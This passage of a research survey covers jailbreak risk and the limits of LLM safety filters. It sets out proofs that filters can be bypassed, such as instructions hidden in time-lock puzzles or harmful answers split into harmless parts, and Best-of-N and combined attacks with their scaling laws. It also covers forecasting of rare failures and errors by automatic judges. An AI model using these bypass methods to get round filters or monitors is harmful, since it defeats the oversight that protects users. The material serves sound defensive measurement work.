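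The encoding argument is weaker in practice than it looks. The proof uses a code that turns forbidden texts into permitted ones, but to write down such a code, a user would often need to have the forbidden texts already. Glukhov and colleagues note that real attackers usually lack this knowledge and would have to use a general-purpose code. The model must also encode the text without mistakes. The proof does not cover a filter that checks the prompt together with the output, which may detect the request for an encoding.

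The third argument is that a user can assemble a harmful answer from harmless ones. For example, the functions that make up a piece of ransomware are each unobjectionable, and a user can ask for them in separate conversations. A filter can classify every answer correctly and still fail to prevent the harm, which comes from combining them. In the extreme case, a filter that permits only two different answers lets through one bit of information per answer, so extracting a forbidden text of 1,000 characters, at 8 bits each, would take 8,000 questions.

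This argument depends on what the user already knows. Someone who asks a model for the letters of a forbidden text one at a time learns nothing, because they must know the text to ask for the right letters. Glukhov and colleagues accept that the danger must be assessed case by case. They conclude that developers should treat this as a computer security problem and use measures such as access control and user monitoring, rather than expect a better classifier to solve it.

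### Filters with less computing power than the model

A filter that screens every prompt has to run quickly and use little compute. The main theorem in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) concerns filters that run much faster than the model they protect. It proves that for any source of sufficiently varied harmless prompts, there is a language model, and a source of adversarial prompts that make this model produce harmful outputs, such that no such filter can tell the adversarial prompts from the harmless ones.

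The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic tool from 1996. A typical puzzle asks for the value of

r^(2^t) mod n

where n is the product of two large primes. Whoever made the puzzle knows the primes and can use them to shorten the exponent, so that a few thousand multiplications are enough for an n of 2,048 bits. Cryptographers assume that everyone else has to square r over and over, t times in a row, and that extra processors don't help. If t is a billion, making the puzzle is easy and solving it is slow. In the proof, an ordinary-looking prompt contains an instruction locked in such a puzzle. The model has time to solve the puzzle and follow the instruction. The filter does not have enough time, and without the solution the prompt looks like any other.

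The theorem proves that such a model exists. Ball and colleagues built the model for the proof and admit that its behaviour may be contrived, so a firm can't conclude from the theorem that its own assistant would unlock and follow hidden instructions. But they argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often turned into real ones. They cite a flaw in Ethereum contracts that had looked artificial until attackers used it in 2016 to steal over 60 million dollars. *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025) reports that the gap in computing power between light filters and the models they protect can be exploited in deployed systems.

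The main theorem does not apply to a filter as powerful as the model. Ball and colleagues object that a developer who used such a filter would need to align it, and might as well use it in place of the model. This objection is weaker if the filter only has to classify text, since it may then be easier to make safe than a model that has to answer every request. Ball and colleagues also prove theorems about stronger filters, but these require a model that cooperates with the attacker, for example by sharing a secret key.

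For output filters, Ball and colleagues prove that harmful outputs can be indistinguishable from safe ones even to a filter with more computing power than the model. They also construct the definition of harm used here, which depends on a message locked in a puzzle inside the output. The model has the solution because it generates the puzzle, but the filter can't solve it in a reasonable time. They point out that output filters are trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. The theorem is relevant to outputs whose consequences are hard to foresee, such as a complicated business plan, and not to an email with a confidential file attached. They also extend the results to filters that rewrite prompts, under assumptions about watermarks that survive the rewriting.

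All of these theorems are about filters without access to the model's internals. The proofs do not cover defences that use the internals, but such access does not provide a guarantee either. *BarrierSteer* (2026) describes a defence that steers a model's internal states away from regions associated with harm, and explicitly states that it offers no worst-case guarantee. The training data are finite while the possible states are practically unlimited, and a state that looks safe can still lead to unsafe text. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) used formal verification on filters built from BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B and found gaps in the safe region of every one. Those gaps are in the space of internal representations, so an attacker would still need a text that leads to one of them.

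### Theorems that assume continuity

Some recent impossibility results use geometric arguments. *The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) proves that a defence that rewrites prompts before the model sees them can't have three properties at once: similar prompts get similar rewrites, safe prompts pass through unchanged, and every prompt ends up strictly safe. Suppose, for example, that prompts are the numbers from 0 to 1 and that those below 0.5 are safe. The defence leaves every number below 0.5 unchanged. If it also gives similar prompts similar rewrites, meaning that it is continuous, it must leave 0.5 unchanged too, and 0.5 is not strictly safe.

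The prompt at 0.5 is only borderline. To show that some prompts remain clearly unsafe, Bhatt and colleagues must assume that the risk score rises steeply enough near the boundary. The theorem also requires a connected space, one without gaps, whereas text consists of separate tokens. For finite sets of prompts, they prove instead that a defence that makes every prompt safe must rewrite some different prompts identically. A developer may well want that, so that a thousand different forbidden requests end in the same refusal. A filter that simply blocks some prompts is not continuous, and Bhatt and colleagues list such filters, along with safety training, output filters and human review, as defences that their theorem does not restrict. They checked the proofs by computer, which rules out errors in the derivation but can't show that the assumptions fit a real system.

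*Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026) uses a stronger kind of smoothness, real analyticity. If two real-analytic functions agree on a small open region, they agree on the whole connected space around it. A model that is analytic in its inputs therefore can't exactly meet one requirement on harmful inputs and a conflicting one on harmless inputs. The proof does not rule out a model that meets both so closely that nobody would notice the difference.

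### From existence to the cost of the search

A proof that a successful attack prompt exists does not show that anyone can find it. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, prove that many common network components are almost always surjective, meaning that every output has some input that produces it. They take this to mean that harmful outputs are reachable in principle. But the proof does not establish how hard it is to find the inputs that produce them, and the inputs to these components are continuous vectors, while a user can only send tokens.

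Cryptography shows that something can exist and still be practically impossible to find. Every message encrypted with a 128-bit key has a key that decrypts it, but trying all the possible keys at a billion billion per second would take about ten trillion years, so people rightly consider the message safe. If finding a jailbreak were equally hard, the theorem of Wolf and colleagues would still be true, but the jailbreaks it proves to exist would pose no practical threat.

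An attacker doesn't have to search blindly through the roughly 10^1974 possible prompts of 28 sentences, with 15 tokens per sentence and a vocabulary of 50,000. Wolf and colleagues prove that, under an extra condition on how much the log ratio varies, most sufficiently long texts sampled from P₋ will work. The difficulty of an attack then depends on how well the attacker can imitate P₋. In the experiment, the fine-tuned copy of Llama imitated it well enough, but an attacker who can fine-tune a model in this way already has one that misbehaves. The theorem doesn't establish how hard an attack on a closed model would be.

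Ciphers also differ because cryptographers have spent decades looking for shortcuts, and their confidence rests on not having found any. None of these theorems shows that jailbreaks are hard to find, and safety training was not designed around a problem known to be hard. Of the results here, only the main theorem of Ball and colleagues compares the time the attacker and the filter need. It shows that an attacker can generate adversarial prompts about as quickly as harmless ones, while the filter would need far more time to recognise them, but it applies only to a model built for the proof. For models in use, researchers have to find out by experiment how many attempts an attacker needs.

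## Experiments that repeat the attempt many times

An attacker who gets a refusal can try again. If every attempt on a request succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all N attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^N, and at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. At p = 1%, this is 63% after 100 attempts and 99.996% after 1,000. Putting the measured single-attempt rate into this formula in place of p does not reliably give ASR@N, the attack success rate when the attacker may make N attempts on each request.

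The result is right only if p is the same for every request. Suppose instead that 10% of the requests have p = 0.1 and the other 90% have p = 0.0001. The single-attempt rate is still about 1%, but repetition now helps the attacker much less:

| Attempts per request | ASR if every request has p = 0.01 | ASR in the mixed case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 6.6% |
| 100 | 63% | 11% |
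| 1,000 | 99.996% | 19% |
| 10,000 | practically 100% | 67% |

In the mixed case, the attacker breaks the easy tenth of the requests within a few dozen attempts, then makes little progress until N runs into the thousands. Any spread in p has a similar effect. Because (1 − p)^N is convex in p, more requests remain unbroken when p varies between them than when every request has the average p. Putting the average into the formula therefore gives an upper limit on ASR@N.

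A tester who estimates p separately for each request can make the opposite error and underestimate the ASR. In the mixed case, 99% of the hard requests would show no success in 100 attempts, so the tester would set their p to zero and count them as safe however large N becomes. This method predicts an ASR@10,000 of about 11%. The formula with the average p predicts practically 100%, and the true figure is 67%.

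The average applies to an attacker who would accept any forbidden answer and picks a new request at random for each attempt. In the mixed case, this attacker has a 64% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. For an attacker who wants one particular answer, the relevant number is the p of that request, which is probably one of the hard ones.

### Best-of-N jailbreaking

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) measured how much repeated attempts help an attacker against the leading models of that year. They made up to 10,000 attempts on each of 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark. For each attempt, they made a new random variation of the request's spelling and capitalisation and sampled a new response at temperature 1. GPT-4o graded the responses, and the researchers then checked by hand every response it flagged. They counted a response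 as a success if it gave the user relevant harmful information, even if incomplete.

With 10,000 attempts per request, the attack succeeded on 89% of the requests to GPT-4o, 78% of those to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% of those to Gemini 1.5 Pro. When the researchers made each request only once and without variation, Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6% of them and Gemini 1.5 Pro with none. With 100 attempts per request, the attack still succeeded on 41% of the requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and on 50% of those to GPT-4o at a total cost of about $9. These models are now outdated, and developers have since published figures for repeated attempts on newer ones.

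Over 500 attempts on three of the models, randomly varying the request produced a success rate 3.5 to 22 times as high as repeating it in its original wording. Most of the useful randomness therefore came from the input. Sampling at temperature 0 lowered the final success rate by only 0.7 percentage points for Claude 3 Opus, but by 27.7 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

The results also show that p varies between requests. Hughes and colleagues ranked the requests by how many attempts each one took, and the rankings for most pairs of models had correlations of 0.6 to 0.8. A request that took relatively many attempts on one model usually did so on another.

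Successful prompts often failed when Hughes and colleagues sent them again. They sent each one 100 times at temperature 1, and on average it produced a harmful response 30% of the time for text, 25% for images and 15% for audio. For text, the averages for individual models ranged from 15% to 46%. At temperature 0, a prompt tended either to work nearly every time or to fail nearly every time. The researchers conclude that the attack exploits randomness in the system and does not discover reliably harmful patterns.

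But 30% is high compared with a typical attempt. If a variation's success probability is p, and the attacker keeps whichever variation happens to succeed, the expected success rate on resampling is

E[p²] / E[p]

where the averages run over all variations of the request. If every variation had the same p, this would equal p. Yet 29 to 47% of the eventual successes on the Claude and GPT models took more than 100 attempts, which suggests a p of around 1% or less for those requests. The random variations therefore do find wordings that work better than average, though few that work every time. An attacker who needs only one harmful answer does not need a reliable prompt.

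### Fitting a power law

Hughes and colleagues found that their curves roughly followed

−log(ASR@N) = a · N^(−b)

which is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. They fitted a and b to the first 1,000 attempts and predicted the success rate at the end of the run, after 10,000 attempts for text and 7,200 for images and audio. The predictions were off by 4.6 percentage points on average. Where the final success rate was high, they were consistently too low.

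The formula was a description of the data, without a reason for its shape. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, derived a similar law from the spread of p across requests. They assume that p follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions on the interval from 0 to 1, with density

p^(α−1) · (1 − p)^(β−1) / B(α, β)

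Here B(α, β) is the constant that makes the total probability 1. The parameter α controls how many requests have a p close to zero, and a smaller α means more of them. A request with probability p survives N attempts with probability (1 − p)^N, so the share of requests still unbroken is the average of this quantity over the distribution:

1 − ASR@N = ∫ (1 − p)^N · p^(α−1) · (1 − p)^(β−1) / B(α, β) dp = B(α, β + N) / B(α, β)

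The extra factor (1 − p)^N only changes β to β + N, which is why the integral has an exact solution. For large N, the ratio is close to

C · N^(−α), with C = Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. The unbroken share thus falls as N to the power −α. The reason is that the requests that survive N attempts are mostly those with p below about 1/N, and under a Beta distribution the share of such requests is proportional to (1/N)^α. When ASR@N is close to 1, −log(ASR@N) is nearly equal to the unbroken share, so the law matches the earlier formula with b = α.

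To predict ASR@N, a tester makes n attempts on each request, estimates α from the number of successes per request, and calculates

ASR@N = 1 − (1 − ASR@n) · (n/N)^α

For example, if 100 attempts leave 25% of the requests unbroken and α is 0.37, then 1,000 attempts should leave 25% × 10^(−0.37), or about 11%. The estimate of α treats a request with no successes as evidence that its p is small, but does not set p to zero.

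Feng and colleagues tested this on the same 159 HarmBench requests, using all twelve combinations of three attacks, two models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 8B) and two automatic judges. They made 10,000 attempts per request to establish the true ASR@1,000, then predicted it from random samples of 100 attempts. The average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the method that estimates each request's p separately. The paper's introduction gives the average error as 1.25, but the twelve errors in its results table average 1.66.

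The method can also estimate how many attempts an attacker needs to reach a given success rate. Using data from 200 attempts per request, Feng and colleagues predicted that one attack would need 466 attempts to succeed on 95% of the requests, and the actual number was 484. In two other cases, they predicted 382 and 197 attempts, and the actual numbers were 320 and 223.

An attack's ranking can change with N. Against GPT-4.1-mini, a model trained to write adversarial suffixes did better than random variations on single attempts, but the random variations had overtaken it by the fifteenth. After 1,000 attempts, according to one of the judges, they had broken 93% of the requests and the trained attacker 75%. The fitted values of α were 0.37 and 0.16. The trained attacker was good at requests it could break at all, but left many with a p near zero. A defender who compares attacks by their single-attempt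 rates could thus prepare for the wrong one. (One passage in the paper links a small α with fast growth in risk, but the formula and these results show the opposite.)

The Beta assumption passed a statistical test in nine of the twelve combinations. In the other three, unusually many requests had observed success rates near 0 or 1. The assumption also implies that every request has a p above zero and so breaks eventually. Feng and colleagues give a variant in which a fraction π of requests is unbreakable and ASR@N levels off at 1 − π. In the mixed example, a tester would struggle to distinguish unbreakable requests from those that very rarely break. If 143 of the 159 requests had p = 0.0001, 100 attempts on each would produce only about 1.4 successes on average, and often none, as would always happen if p were 0.

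### A crossover to exponential decay

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026) argue in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* that weak attacks follow a power law and that strong ones succeed much faster. The attacks they studied add adversarial text to the request, which they call prompt injection. But the text comes from the user, so these attacks are jailbreaks in this report's terms.

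Their explanation also starts from the spread of p, but they drop the assumption that some requests have a p arbitrarily close to zero. Let p_min be the lowest per-attempt probability in the population, and let μ = −log(1 − p_min). They assume that the share of requests close to this minimum follows a power law with exponent ν. Each request's chance of surviving k attempts then splits into a factor of (1 − p_min)^k, which all requests share, and a factor for how much easier the request is than the hardest one. Averaging over the requests gives

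1 − ASR@k ≈ C · e^(−μk) · k^(−ν)

If p_min is zero, μ is also zero, and the formula reduces to the power law of Feng and colleagues with ν = α. If p_min is above zero, the exponential factor eventually dominates. The unbroken share then shrinks exponentially, although the paper calls this exponential growth in the attack success rate.

The exponential factor can go unnoticed in a short test. With p_min = 0.001, it reduces the unbroken share by only 10% after 100 attempts, but by 63% after 1,000 and by a factor of about 22,000 after 10,000. A tester who stopped at 100 attempts would probably find that a power law fits the results well.

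Halder and colleagues tested open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, using a small language model as the judge. Without added text, p was close to zero for most requests to Llama 3.2 3B. Adding an optimised string raised the lowest p to about 0.1, which gives even the hardest request only a 0.5% chance of surviving 50 attempts. Strong attacks also made the unbroken share fall faster than a power law for Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 32B. For one of OpenAI's closed models, the share stayed close to a power law under attack, which the researchers take as a sign that attack success keeps growing more slowly against stronger models. Their curves can't show unbroken shares much below one in a thousand, so the evidence for an exponential fall comes from shares above that level.

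They also built a simplified model from the physics of disordered magnets to explain why the two regimes occur. In this model, a response is a row of tokens, each with the value +1 or −1, and the unsafe responses form a cluster of low-energy arrangements. The attack acts like a magnetic field that pulls the tokens towards this cluster. A weak field preserves the power law but makes its exponent somewhat larger, while a strong field produces exponential decay. The simplified model agrees with the language models only qualitatively. It shows one way a stronger attack could cause the crossover, but the formula itself requires only the assumption about p_min.

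### An exponent that drifts

Biroli disputes both accounts. He argues that the exponent is never constant and that a finite test set can produce the exponential crossover. His experiments on small models supported the view that failure rates are spread unevenly across phrasings.

His starting point is a trap model, a type of model that physicists use for glasses, in which a particle sits in a dip until random thermal motion carries it over the edge. Here the dip is the model's tendency to refuse. For one variation of a request,

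p = exp(−A − H/T)

with a maximum of 1. A is a barrier that belongs to the request, H is a further barrier that differs at random between variations, and T is the sampling temperature. When he ran one model at five temperatures, A stayed roughly constant and the other term changed in proportion to 1/T, as the formula requires.

Averaging p over the variations gives each request a single effective barrier, E = −log(average p). Across requests, Biroli finds that E roughly follows a normal distribution, with a mean m and a standard deviation σ. The requests that survive N attempts are mostly those with E above log N. In the tail of a normal distribution, the share beyond a given point falls faster and faster as the point moves outwards. The unbroken share therefore has no fixed exponent. For very large N, its local exponent (the percentage by which the share falls when N rises by 1%) grows roughly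 as

(log N − m) / σ²

The cleanest evidence for the drift comes from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on which Biroli made 10,000 attempts at each of 400 requests from AdvBench, another public collection. The local exponent rose from 0.33 at 30 attempts to 0.49 at 100, 0.74 at 1,000 and 0.89 at 3,000. With a stricter judge, it rose from 0.13 to 0.65 over the same range. The Beta distribution also produces some drift, but that drift ends once N is well above β, and the highest β that Feng and colleagues fitted was about 16.

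He then compared forecasts by fitting each law to the first 100 variations and predicting the unbroken share at up to 10,000. On the 7-billion-parameter model, his law was off by a factor of about 1.2 on average and the Beta law by about 1.9. On a 3-billion-parameter model, the factors were about 1.2 and 1.7, and the two laws were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts. His better forecast used far more data, with 300 responses to each of the 100 variations, or 30,000 per request, compared with the 100 attempts per request that Feng and colleagues used.

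The two papers also measure error differently, which makes the Beta law look better in one than in the other. In one test by Feng and colleagues, the predicted ASR@1,000 was 96.4% and the true value was 98.7%. The prediction was off by 2.3 percentage points, but the predicted share of unbroken requests was 2.7 times the true share. When an attack has already broken most requests, a small error in the success rate can be a large relative error in the number that remain safe.

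### The hardest request in the test set

With a finite set of R requests, the measured unbroken share is the average of R terms:

(1/R) · Σᵢ (1 − pᵢ)^N

Each term shrinks exponentially as N grows, and the one with the lowest p shrinks most slowly. Once N is well above 1/p_min, the other terms are negligible and the sum is close to (1 − p_min)^N / R. For any finite test set whose requests all have a p above zero, the sum therefore eventually decays exponentially, whatever distribution the requests came from.

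Biroli observed this in his own data. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the curve followed his law until about 100 attempts, then dropped away as the hardest request began to dominate it. When he recalculated the curve for random subsets of the 400 requests, the drop came later for larger subsets, which should not happen if the drop were a property of the model.

That experiment does not establish what happened in the tests by Halder and colleagues. Biroli did not reanalyse their data. His attacks were random noise, added mostly to the model's internal representation of the text, and his framework excludes the optimised attacks used in those tests. An optimised attack could well raise p for every request, including those outside the test set. Running the optimised attacks on progressively larger test sets would show which explanation is right, because the crossover would move to higher N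 if it were a finite-set effect but stay in about the same place if p had a real lower limit.

Errors by the judge can also produce an apparent lower limit on p. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses would give a model that never fails an ASR@100 of 63%. When Biroli labelled 500 responses by hand without seeing the judges' verdicts, he found that only 14% of the successes counted by his main judge were harmful, compared with 79% for a stricter judge, the classifier that comes with HarmBench. On the 20 hardest requests, he considered only 2 of 97 responses flagged by the main judge alone to be harmful. The early drop for the 3-billion-parameter model therefore came mostly from the main judge's mistakes. With the stricter judge, his fitted law puts the drop at about 20,000 attempts.

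This problem gets worse with repetition, because each additional attempt gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. Hughes and colleagues guarded against it by reviewing flagged responses by hand. Feng and colleagues and Halder and colleagues relied on automatic judges for their curves, so some of the requests they counted as broken may never have produced a harmful answer. Checking the hardest requests by hand takes a defender little work compared with running thousands of extra attempts, and those requests determine the end of the curve.

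### What the choice of law changes for a defender

Suppose a defender tests a model with 100 attempts per request and finds 25% of the requests unbroken, with a local exponent of 0.5 at that point. The forecast for 10,000 attempts depends on what the defender assumes about the hardest requests:

| Assumption | Unbroken after 10,000 attempts | ASR@10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of requests are unbreakable, and the rest follow a power law | 10.3% | 89.7% |
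| Fixed exponent, as in the law of Feng and colleagues | 2.5% | 97.5% |
| Exponent rises by 0.25 with each tenfold increase in attempts, about as Biroli measured up to 1,000 attempts on the larger Qwen model | 0.8% | 99.2% |
| Every request has p of at least 0.001, as in the crossover of Halder and colleagues | 0.0002% | 99.9998% |

All four assumptions fit the same measurement, and under each of them a persistent attacker will usually succeed. The choice between them matters mainly to a defender who hopes the model will keep refusing particular requests. Out of 1,000 forbidden requests, the model would still refuse about 100 under the first assumption, 25 under the second, 8 under the third and none under the last.

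Unless some requests are truly unbreakable, the fixed exponent is the optimistic choice, because the unbroken share falls faster under both rival laws. Feng and colleagues' forecasts also erred toward optimism, underestimating the true success rate in nine of their twelve combinations and overestimating it in two. They report this bias without explaining it, but an exponent that rises with N would produce it. A defender who uses their method should therefore treat its forecast as more likely too low than too high.

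How to interpret the crossover depends on which requests the defender cares about. If the test set is the complete list of things the model must never do, the exponential decay is real, even if it comes from the list's finite length, and the attacker will break the last item at about the predicted time. If the test set is a sample from a much larger range of possible requests, the same curve exaggerates the risk, because the larger range probably contains harder requests than the sample does. The tail is also sensitive to the choice of requests. When Biroli fitted his law to half of his requests and predicted the other half, the error for the smaller model with his main judge was a factor of about 3, because one or two requests determined the tail of each half.

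How far ahead a defender can forecast also depends on how far such predictions have been tested. Hughes and colleagues tested predictions at up to ten times the number of attempts they had measured. Feng and colleagues predicted ASR@1,000 from 50 attempts per request, a twentyfold extrapolation, with an average error of 2.3 percentage points. Biroli tested predictions at up to a hundred times the measured number, but only on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. In most of these tests, the attacks succeeded on most requests, so the results are less informative about a model that resists nearly everything in the first 100 attempts.

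Biroli found a partial exception when he also attacked the 3-billion-parameter model with 200 HarmBench requests. According to the stricter judge, 86 of them had still not succeeded after 1,950 attempts. When fitted to the first 50 attempts, all the laws he compared predicted the share of requests that had not succeeded to within about 10%, so the choice of law mattered little over that range.

### When attempts are not independent

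All these formulas assume that the attempts on a given request are independent and have the same p. The experiments with random variations meet these conditions by design, because every attempt uses a new variation and a new response. The conditions may not hold for real attackers and real services.

Attempts that repeat the same wording share its strengths and weaknesses. At temperature 0, the model gives nearly the same reply each time, and Hughes and colleagues found that 500 plain repetitions at this setting gained the attacker very little. More generally, Biroli proves that several responses to one variation are never more likely to include a success than the same number of responses to different variations. A firm that tests its assistant by repeating each request word for word may therefore underestimate what an attacker who scrambles words at random can do.

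The provider can also make later attempts harder, for example by suspending an account after several flagged requests. Unless the attacker can open new accounts, they then cannot make as many attempts as the right-hand side of the curve assumes. This lowers the risk without changing p, the chance that a single request succeeds, so a test of the model alone will not show the benefit.

Separate experiments cover attackers who raise p by learning from their failures. An attacker can also raise p without learning, by combining methods. Hughes and colleagues added their random variations to another published attack, which on its own succeeded on 6.3% of the requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The combination reached a success rate of 74% with 274 attempts per request, compared with about 6,000 for the random variations alone. A forecast based on either attack alone would not have predicted this result.

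## What a test with few or no failures can establish

A tester who sees no failures has no curve to extrapolate, but can still calculate an upper limit on the failure rate. If each test fails with probability p, independently of the others, all n tests pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The largest p that would still give a clean run 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

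If n tests produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 1,000 clean tests the limit is 0.3%, so the result is compatible with anything from zero to about 3,000 failures in a million uses. One developer's clean result in 129 browser scenarios is compatible with a failure rate of up to 2.3%. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, and two failures to 6.3/n. To show with the same confidence that a model fails less than once in a million uses, a tester would need three million clean tests. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that, because people use these models so heavily, events that nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent after release.

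The number of independent tests is often smaller than the number of responses. Suppose a tester runs 10 scenarios 100 times each and sees no failures. If some scenarios are vulnerable and others are not, these 1,000 responses cover only 10 of the possible scenarios. The tester can't rule out, at 95% confidence, that 26% of all scenarios are vulnerable.

The limit also holds only if the prompts in actual use resemble those in the test. In the earlier example of a model with rare bad phrasings, a test of 1,000 random phrasings with no failures correctly puts an upper limit of 0.3% on the average failure rate, but an attacker who knows a bad phrasing still succeeds 90% of the time.

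### Forecasting rare behaviours

A pass or fail result discards information about how close the model came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to use that information in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a sampled response to it shows the behaviour in question. A query is one exact text sent to the model, so this is the per-attempt probability p for that wording. Measuring p distinguishes between two queries that both get a refusal in a test when one has a p of 1% and the other a p of one in a billion.

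When a model receives many queries, much of the risk comes from the few with the highest p. Jones and colleagues therefore estimate how high p is for the top one in n queries, where n can be far larger than the number tested. They use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the size of a hundred-year flood from a shorter record. According to one of its theorems, the maximum of many independent draws tends towards one of three types of distribution under fairly general conditions. Jones and colleagues assume the type called Gumbel for the score

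ψ = −log(−log p)

which rises with p and can take any value, positive or negative. In the upper tail, the logarithm of the share of queries that score above s is then roughly a straight line:

log Pr[ψ > s] ≈ a · s + b, with a below zero

The method fits a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting the left side to log(1/n) gives the score that the top one in n queries should reach.

Suppose the line fitted to 1,000 test queries gives a p of 10^(−6) for the top 1% and 10^(−4) for the top 0.1%. The size of the exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4. Because the line is straight, it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in n. The top one in 10,000 queries should then have a p of about 0.2%, and the top one in 100,000 a p of about 1.7%. A tester who took one response to each of the 1,000 queries would probably have seen no failures, but a deployment with 100,000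 queries would probably include one that causes a failure about once in 60 attempts.

The case for the Gumbel type rests partly on an analogy with how language models improve during training, so the method has to be judged by the accuracy of its forecasts. To test it, Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, had a model without the usual refusals write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested two Claude models and their base models.

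The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If the 72% and the average cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of 3,000 or more on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores instead of only the highest ones, was too low 72% of the time and had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude.

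In most of these experiments, p was the probability that the model would give one fixed sentence containing the dangerous information. This probability is quick to compute, but it leaves out every other way of giving the same answer, so it was usually tiny. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled at least 100 responses per query and counted those that contained a telltale keyword. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5. This measure is closer to what a developer needs, although a keyword can also appear in a useless answer.

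Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one failure when each of n queries gets one response:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) ⋯ (1 − pₙ)

This chance can be high even when no single query has a high p, because small probabilities add up over many queries.

All these forecasts assume that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. The experiments included no attackers who adapt, and extrapolated by a factor of about 1,000 at most. In the worked example, a query with a p of 1.7% turns up about once in 100,000 draws. An attacker who learns from refusals and produces such queries 100 times as often would find one after about 1,000. An attacker can also write queries that the test's generator would never produce, and the fitted line does not cover those. The method is better suited to accidental failures, or to large numbers of people using the same kinds of attack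 the developer tested.

### Cheaper estimates of small probabilities

Measuring a small p by plain repetition takes many samples. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the number by sampling from an altered copy of the model, whose internal activations they shift towards compliance. They then correct for the alteration by weighting each response yᵢ:

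estimated p = (1/k) · Σᵢ J(yᵢ) · P(yᵢ) / Q(yᵢ)

One method estimates how often a model gives harmful responses by sampling from an altered copy of it. A judge decides whether each response is harmful, and the method weights each harmful one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. If the copy gives a certain harmful response 1,000 times as often as the original, that response counts for one-thousandth. With 500 samples, the method can estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. It requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on a closed model.

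Angell and colleagues also sampled 10,000 responses to each of 313 harmful requests without an attack. With one response per request at temperature 0, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B both failed on 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 samples per request at temperature 1, Llama had failed at least once on 74.0% and Qwen on 63.9%. Olmo 3 7B went from 0.3% to 17.9%. Two models with the same result in a short test can therefore carry different risks.

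Wording mattered even when nobody was trying to attack the model. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 paraphrases of each request. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated p rose from about one in a million for the original to 19% for the worst paraphrase. They then used a random 30% of the 7,725 paraphrases to forecast the worst p among the rest, and the forecasts were close. Because the split was random, paraphrases of the same request fell on both sides, so the experiment tested new wordings of familiar requests more than new requests. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) applies the forecasting method of Jones and colleagues to agents, and trains the agents so that their worst cases become easier to forecast.

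*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate the probability of an extreme response without access to the model's internals. A tester generates random prompts, keeps those with the most extreme responses, generates variations whose responses are at least as extreme, and repeats. The estimate is the product of the shares kept at each stage and the share of the last group that passes a set threshold. If the tester keeps the top tenth three times and 20% of the last group pass, the estimate is 0.1³ × 0.2, or one in 5,000. The method worked with as few as 200 evaluations, and the researchers applied it to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ten open models. But they measured excessively long and repetitive outputs, not broken safety instructions. Their estimates also varied substantially with the distribution of prompts,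 and they warn against reading the estimates as frequencies in actual use.

### Errors by the judge

These estimates depend on how accurately the judge labels the responses. In the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, the translation attack's success rate was 96.0% according to the keyword check, 62.7% according to a trained classifier and 2.7% according to the model judge. For the unchanged requests that Llama 2 received 100 times each, the keyword check gave 100%, the classifier 80%, the model judge 50% and an informal manual review about 42%. Some responses that passed the keyword check were incoherent text containing words from the request. The manual review relied on one researcher's subjective criteria, but it agreed well with the model judge on the cases it had flagged.

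Repetition magnifies a judge's false positives, as it did in Biroli's tests. Let t be the share of real successes that the judge recognises, known as its recall, and let f be the share of harmless responses that it wrongly flags. If a request counts as broken once the judge flags any of N responses, the chance that it counts as broken is

1 − (1 − t · p − f · (1 − p))^N

Suppose p is 5% for a tenth of the requests and zero for the rest, and the judge has a recall of 90% and wrongly flags only 0.5% of harmless responses:

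| Attempts per request | True ASR | Measured ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 4.0% | 8.4% |
| 100 | 9.9% | 45% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 99% |

After 1,000 attempts, the judge's mistakes make a model that safely refuses 90% of the requests look almost completely broken. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend checking a judge on the whole procedure, including the selection among responses, because a judge that does well on single responses can still fail this way.

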